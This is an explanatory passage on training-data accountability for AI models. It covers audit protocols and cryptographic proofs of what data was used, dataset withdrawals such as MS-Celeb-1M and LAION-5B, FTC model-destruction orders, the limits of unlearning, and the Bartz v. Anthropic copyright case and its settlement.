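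The checks are better at catching developers who claim data they didn't use than those who hide data they did. When the researchers secretly added 5% more data from GitHub to one stretch of training, the memorization test found nothing, because the auditor can't test items missing from the developer's list. Retraining that stretch exposed the addition. But a developer who added a modest amount of data to only a few stretches could escape detection, so a small source such as a birdwatching forum would be easy to hide. Choi and colleagues say the protocol can't yet detect copyright violations. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns partly from data produced during training, so nobody can fix the dataset in advance.

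The auditor sees nearly everything a company would want to keep secret. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust for training data, predicts that commercial developers will be reluctant to reveal this much. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust.

### Proofs that keep the data secret

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies this to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less computation because it trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The proofs cover every step of the calculation, and the system was tested on Llama models with up to 13 billion weights. The largest of these is bigger than the model Choi and colleagues used, but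 fine-tuning takes much less computation than pretraining.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) connects such a proof to a dataset's records. The developer publishes a short cryptographic commitment to a manifest of the data's sources, licences and processing steps, then proves that the fine-tuning followed the manifest. Each training step took 17 to 31 seconds to prove, so 1,000 steps would take about five to nine hours. The final proof was 4 to 6 megabytes, and anyone could check it in under 0.2 seconds. These figures need independent confirmation because the paper is oddly put together, with long digressions on Wi-Fi sensing.

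Neither system proves anything about the data used to train the original model. If its developer had pretrained it on Ana's forum, even a perfect proof of the fine-tuning wouldn't show that.

A developer can also keep a log, which is less demanding than a proof. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (Chen, Liu and Fayek, 2026) describes FG-Trac, a system that records when a training program used each item, in what role, and with what estimated influence. FG-Trac hashes the log entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs until a single hash remains, which the developer posts on a blockchain. A person with permission can ask for the entries about their data and check them against that hash. Checking one entry in a log of a million takes only about 20 other hashes.

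If the developer later edits a log entry, the hashes no longer match. But the developer's own software writes the log, so a dishonest developer could leave Ana's data out from the start. Chen and colleagues tested the system on an image network and a medical model, not on a large language model. The system is best suited to a hospital that wants to show patients how it used their scans and has no reason to hide any scans.

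### Lawful use and proof of absence

A developer that trains on pirated books can pass all these tests. If it declares Books3 as a source and trains on exactly the data it declared, Choi's auditor will find its account true. If a manifest lists Books3 with an "MIT licence", a proof tied to that manifest shows that the developer used the listed data, but not that the licence was valid. Someone still has to trace the permissions back to the rights holders.

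Proving that a developer didn't use something is harder than proving that it did. Failing to detect a page is very weak evidence that the developer didn't use it. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 50% chance that her post was in the training data, and the test that catches 3.8% of used documents doesn't flag it. The chance falls only to 49.3%.

An auditor who had the complete training data, and had confirmed that nothing was missing, could show that Ana's exact paragraphs weren't in it. To show that the developer hadn't used them in any form, the auditor would also have to rule out translations, paraphrases and synthetic text from another model that had trained on her post.

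## What happens when a dataset should not have been used

If an auditor proves that a developer trained on data it had no right to use, a curator may withdraw the dataset, a regulator may order the developer to destroy its models, or a court may make the developer pay. None of these actions automatically affects every copy of the data or every model trained on it.

### A dataset that outlived its withdrawal

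Microsoft published MS-Celeb-1M in 2016 as a public benchmark for face recognition. It contained about ten million images of roughly 100,000 people. They were supposed to be celebrities, but according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), some were people who have to maintain an online presence. Microsoft took the dataset off its website in June 2019. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* attributes the withdrawal to the inclusion of people who weren't celebrities. According to *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020), Microsoft told the Financial Times only that "the research challenge is over".

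Microsoft's withdrawal of MS-Celeb-1M did not remove the copies other people already had, or the models and datasets made from them. A group at Imperial College London offered faces from a cleaned version as training data for a 2019 competition, and published models it had already trained on them. Other researchers used MS-Celeb-1M to build new datasets, including two for testing whether face recognition is fair.

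Peng, Mathur and Narayanan studied what happens after datasets are withdrawn in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021). *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) summarises their findings on MS-Celeb-1M and on DukeMTMC, a dataset of surveillance video from Duke University. Both remained widely available through file-sharing sites and derived datasets, and researchers used them hundreds of times in papers published months after the withdrawals. *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* mentions versions in which researchers added masks to the faces to improve face recognition during the pandemic, and a search by hash would miss these because it finds only exact copies.

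It is less clear how many programs kept using MS-Celeb-1M. An earlier study found 21 GitHub projects still using it, while *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* found four in December 2022. The searches may have covered different projects, so the lower number is weak evidence of a decline.

Some researchers who used the dataset after its withdrawal chose it carefully. *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* used the Imperial College version to study how being in the training data affects whether a model can identify someone. The researchers wanted a realistic dataset so that their results would apply to commercial systems. A complete ban would have prevented this study along with the careless uses.

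Curators who withdraw a dataset can at least explain why. When Microsoft withdrew its dataset, its explanation gave users no reason to delete their copies. After an audit found offensive labels in Tiny Images, another image dataset, its creators withdrew it and publicly acknowledged its shortcomings. Another proposal is to have an independent steward oversee a dataset for as long as people use it, but funding one would be hard.

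### Cleaning LAION-5B

In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 entries in LAION-5B that it suspected of linking to child sexual abuse material. Outside organisations confirmed many of them. LAION took the dataset offline within days. In August 2024 it released a corrected version, Re-LAION-5B, after checking the dataset against lists from child-protection organisations and removing 2,236 links, about one in every 2.5 million in the dataset.

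A corrected version gives users something to switch to, which MS-Celeb-1M's users never had. Anyone with a derived dataset can also compare its links with the new list and delete any that the new list omits. But LAION had only distributed links, so it couldn't delete pictures that developers had already downloaded, or recall models. The Observatory recommended that people stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which Stability AI's partners had trained on LAION data, unless safeguards had been added, but LAION had no power to enforce this.

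Withdrawing a dataset also hinders research. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) found serious problems in an earlier dataset, LAION-400M, but argued against retracting it because outsiders could examine it, whereas companies' private datasets might do more harm without anyone noticing. The paper instead recommended a stricter licence to limit use outside research. A stricter licence is a reasonable response to offensive captions, but no licence could make it acceptable to keep distributing links to child abuse material, so LAION had to take the dataset down until it had removed them.

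### Orders to destroy models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has sometimes ordered companies to destroy both improperly obtained data and the models trained on it. Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement because the company has to give up what it gained from the data.

The law firm Mintz (2024) traces the remedy to the FTC's 2019 case against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had illegally collected Facebook users' data. The company had to delete any algorithms that came from the data "in whole or in part". In January 2021, the FTC settled with Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition. Everalbum had 90 days to destroy every model it had built even partly with improperly obtained data. Gesser, Rubin and Gressel quote a statement that called this requirement an "important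 course correction", because the FTC had previously let some violators keep such technology.

These orders apply to trained models, provided the company can work out which models used the data. A company without training records might have to destroy more models than necessary, or might miss some that used the data. The orders apply only to the company they name, so another company with a copy of the data could keep its models.

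A rule that requires destroying any model trained "in whole or in part" on improperly obtained data suits a face-recognition model trained mostly on one company's photographs. It would be drastic for a language model trained on 15 trillion tokens, since a developer could have to destroy the entire model because of one improperly obtained forum. Regulators would probably hesitate to destroy a product used by millions of people over a tiny share of its training data. Developers know this, so the threat of destruction is less credible for the largest models.

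*Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, a legal study of the remedy, reports that its scope has expanded since 2019 and that other regulators and litigants have begun to invoke it. Support at the FTC itself, however, seems to have weakened. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, contrast the frequent deletion orders under the previous chair, Lina Khan, with two more recent settlements that included none. One, with Disney, concerned children's privacy. The other, announced in March 2026 with the dating site OkCupid and its sister company Match Group Americas, required no payment. Commissioner Mark Meador said that people see deletion as one of "the more extreme measures" but that all options remained available. The FTC has also set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing company. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for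 burdening AI innovation* interprets this decision as a shift in the agency's approach to AI.

In 2014, OkCupid broke its own privacy policy by giving about three million user photographs to Clarifai, a face-recognition company. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* reports that Clarifai deleted the photographs and the models trained on them, and certified this to the FTC on 7 April 2026. The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing. Public attention and a congresswoman's enquiries may have helped bring about the deletion, but it came about 12 years after the transfer, so Clarifai had long been able to use the photographs.

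### Why a model can't simply delete an item

A curator can delete Ana's post by removing one line from a file. A trained model has no such line. During training, each example changes the model's weights slightly:

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient(example, old weights)

Each gradient depends on the current weights, so once a model has trained on Ana's post, every later change to the weights depends partly on that post. Subtracting the change the post made directly would leave its influence on all the later ones.

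The only certain way to remove a post's influence from a model is to go back to a checkpoint from before the model was trained on the post and repeat the rest of the training without it. If the post appeared once at a random point, the developer would have to repeat half the training on average. If five copies were scattered randomly through the data, the developer would have to go back to before the first copy, and the average would rise to five-sixths. Removing one post for each of 99 people would raise it to 99%. Developers of large models can't afford to do this for each request.

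Developers can plan for deletions by dividing the data into, say, 20 parts, training a separate model on each and combining the models' answers. Deleting one item then means retraining only one model, which is about 5% of the work of retraining them all. But each model learns from only a twentieth of the data, which would seriously handicap a language model. And if copies of Ana's post are in several parts, the model for each of those parts has to be retrained.

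Approximate unlearning takes less computation than retraining from scratch. The developer trains the finished model a little further so that it no longer reproduces the unwanted material. This can worsen the model's performance on related subjects, and the material sometimes comes back after more training. The removal is also hard to verify, since membership tests, which check whether a document was in the training data, miss most documents that a model has trained on only once. Many developers also filter a model's output, which can prevent it from repeating someone's words to users but leaves the weights unchanged.

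### Bartz v. Anthropic

The largest financial penalty so far came from a lawsuit over books. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had downloaded Books3 in early 2021, then at least five million books from the pirate library LibGen and two million from another, Pirate Library Mirror. By 2024 it had legal worries about training on pirated books. It bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued in August 2024.

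Judge William Alsup ruled on fair use in June 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025) treats Anthropic's various uses separately:

| What Anthropic did | Fair use? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Copied books to train models | Yes | The use was "exceedingly transformative" |
| Bought printed books and scanned them | Yes | Each scan replaced a copy Anthropic had paid for |
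| Downloaded pirated books and kept them as a library | No | They replaced copies it could have bought |

Anthropic argued that the downloads were justified because it needed books for training. Alsup rejected this partly because the company had kept pirated books even after deciding not to train on them. Buying a copy later didn't undo the infringement either.

Under this ruling, the text of a book alone can't show whether a developer was entitled to have it. Anthropic had pirated copies of Bartz's novel *The Lost Night* from all three libraries, as well as a scan of a printed copy. A model could learn much the same from any of them, but only the scan was lawful. To defend itself, a developer therefore needs a record of where each file came from, when it got the file and whether it paid, not just a list of titles.

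Gaps in the record can also count against a developer. Anthropic had to prove fair use, but resisted showing which copies it had used for training. It had handed over a spreadsheet of its data mixes, then taken it back. Judge Alsup wrote that "all deficiencies must be held against Anthropic". In August he refused to postpone the trial, partly because Anthropic still hadn't explained why it kept the pirated books after it began buying books, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Denied Bid to Delay Groundbreaking AI Copyright Trial* (2025).

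By then he had let the authors sue on behalf of other copyright owners, which greatly increased the potential damages. American law allows up to $150,000 for each work that someone wilfully infringes. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge's Approval* reports that Anthropic described "inordinate pressure" to settle, because it might have owed more than $1 trillion. That total would have required close to the maximum for about seven million works. Many of the files were duplicates, so such a large award was unlikely, but even a small fraction of it could have ruined the company.

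### What the settlement covers

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action, and Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on 20 July 2026. The court's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) puts the payment at about $3,000 for each of 482,460 works before fees, four times the usual minimum of $750. Owners had claimed 91.3% of the works by April.

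A book qualified only if it had a standard identification number and its owner had registered the copyright in time. Many pirated books didn't qualify. *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), from Writer Beware, a blog that warns authors about bad deals, describes how some authors were excluded because their publishers had failed to register their books. Ana's forum post would have no such number and almost certainly no registration, so a settlement on these terms would give her nothing. Writer Beware also reports three appeals filed in August 2026. Two concern lawyers' fees, but the third, from an author or publisher covered by the settlement, could delay the payments substantially.

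The parties' *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) requires Anthropic to destroy the files it downloaded from the two large pirate libraries, along with any copies that originate from them. Anthropic must do this within 30 days of final judgment and certify the destruction in writing, but it may keep files that it has another legal duty to preserve. Books3 isn't covered, and Anthropic can keep the scans and any copies made from them.

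This is difficult to carry out. To train a model, Anthropic made a working copy of each book, then a cleaned copy, then a tokenized copy, which it duplicated repeatedly. It told the court that even estimating the number of copies would be impractical. To comply with the agreement, Anthropic has to distinguish cleaned texts that came from pirated files from those that came from scans. It can do this reliably only if it has a good record of which file each copy was made from. The authors have to rely largely on Anthropic's certificate.

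The agreement doesn't require Anthropic to destroy any models. One author asked for their destruction, but the court ruled that the request went beyond the settlement. Anthropic states in the agreement that no part of the two libraries was in the training data of its commercially released language models. This statement covers only commercially released models, and the 2025 ruling found that Anthropic had used parts of both libraries to train some models. The settlement gives Anthropic no licence for future training, and authors can still sue over anything a model produces.

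### Other courts, other answers

The settlement sets no precedent, and other judges have reasoned differently. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta* in Meta's favour because the authors hadn't produced enough evidence that its models would harm the market for their books. But he thought such harm would often make training unlawful. He also treated Meta's downloads from pirate libraries as part of its training, whereas Alsup had treated Anthropic's library as a separate use. Chhabria therefore gave less weight than Alsup to how the books were acquired and more to evidence about sales.

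In February 2025, Judge Stephanos Bibas rejected a fair-use defence in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. Ross had used summaries from the legal database Westlaw to build a competing search tool. The tool wasn't a generative model, so the case is a limited guide to chatbots, but it shows that developers can lose in court over the training itself as well as over how they obtained the data.

Getty Images, a photograph agency, sued Stability AI in Britain over Stable Diffusion. During the trial, it dropped its main claim, which concerned training, because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in the UK. In November 2025 the High Court rejected its remaining copyright claim, finding that the model was not an "infringing copy" because it didn't store Getty's pictures. Getty won only a limited trademark claim over imitations of its watermark. A week later, a court in Munich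 ruled that song lyrics memorised by OpenAI's models were copies. An order to destroy "all copies" might therefore cover a model in Germany but not in Britain.

More rulings are likely. Dozens of copyright suits against AI companies were pending when the court approved the Bartz settlement, and about 100 authors and publishers who had opted out of it had recently filed their own.

### Whether penalties discourage openness

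A court found that Anthropic's use of the books it had purchased was fair use, but the books it had pirated cost it about $3,000 each, far more than almost any printed book. A developer planning a new dataset therefore has a strong reason to buy books and keep records of the purchases.

A developer has much less reason to publish records of its training data than to keep them. Anthropic had catalogues of titles, identification numbers and hashes for the books it downloaded, which it used to find duplicates, compare categories of books and stop its models from repeating copyrighted text. The court's *Order on Class Certification* (2025) describes how the same records became evidence that could help identify the books and their owners.

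Alsup refused to let the copyright owners of books in Books3 sue as a group because its records were poorer. MLex's *US judge certifies 'pirated books' class of copyright owners suing Anthropic* (2025) quotes him as saying that identifying titles and authors "would be too problematic". Owners of those books can still sue individually, but few can afford to. A developer could conclude that knowing less about a doubtful dataset is safer.

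That would be risky, since Alsup also held missing information against Anthropic. The safest course for a developer is to get its data lawfully, keep complete records in case it has to defend itself, and publish as little as the law allows. This is bad for Ana, who can't find out whether her post was used without suing, and can't easily sue without evidence that it was.

Curators who publish their datasets are especially exposed to scrutiny. The Stanford Internet Observatory could search LAION-5B because LAION had published it. A company that had collected pictures from the same web pages might have the same illegal material, but outsiders couldn't check. If only those who publish their data face consequences, the least open developers gain an advantage.

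### Protection in return for disclosure

One possible solution is a safe harbour, a rule that protects people from some liability if they meet certain conditions. American law already has one for websites that host other people's uploads. A site generally owes no damages for an infringing upload it didn't know about if it removes the material promptly when the copyright owner complains. In *Foundation Models and Fair Use* (2023), Peter Henderson and colleagues at Stanford suggest considering safe harbours for developers who use strong technical tools to limit infringement.

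A safe harbour for training data would need different conditions, because a developer can't promptly remove Ana's post from a model. The law could instead require the developer to disclose its sources, delete disputed items from its datasets and leave them out of the next model, and in return limit damages for honest mistakes. Rights holders could fairly object that this lets developers use their work first and deal with complaints later. The objection would be weaker if the protection excluded anyone who knowingly used a pirate library, as Anthropic did.

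Confidential disclosure to a regulator would protect trade secrets, but developers would still fear lawsuits if claimants could obtain the same documents through a court. A law could forbid claimants to use what a developer told the regulator while leaving them free to gather evidence elsewhere.

The Bartz settlement offers a more useful model for Ana. Its administrator runs a database in which authors can search for their own books, but doesn't publish the full list. A regulator or independent body could run a similar service for training data, so that Ana could enter her forum's address and learn whether a developer had used it. The service would have to limit searches, since competitors might run thousands of them to reconstruct the whole list. It would probably also need a cap on damages, because developers would still resist if every positive answer could lead to a claim for $150,000.
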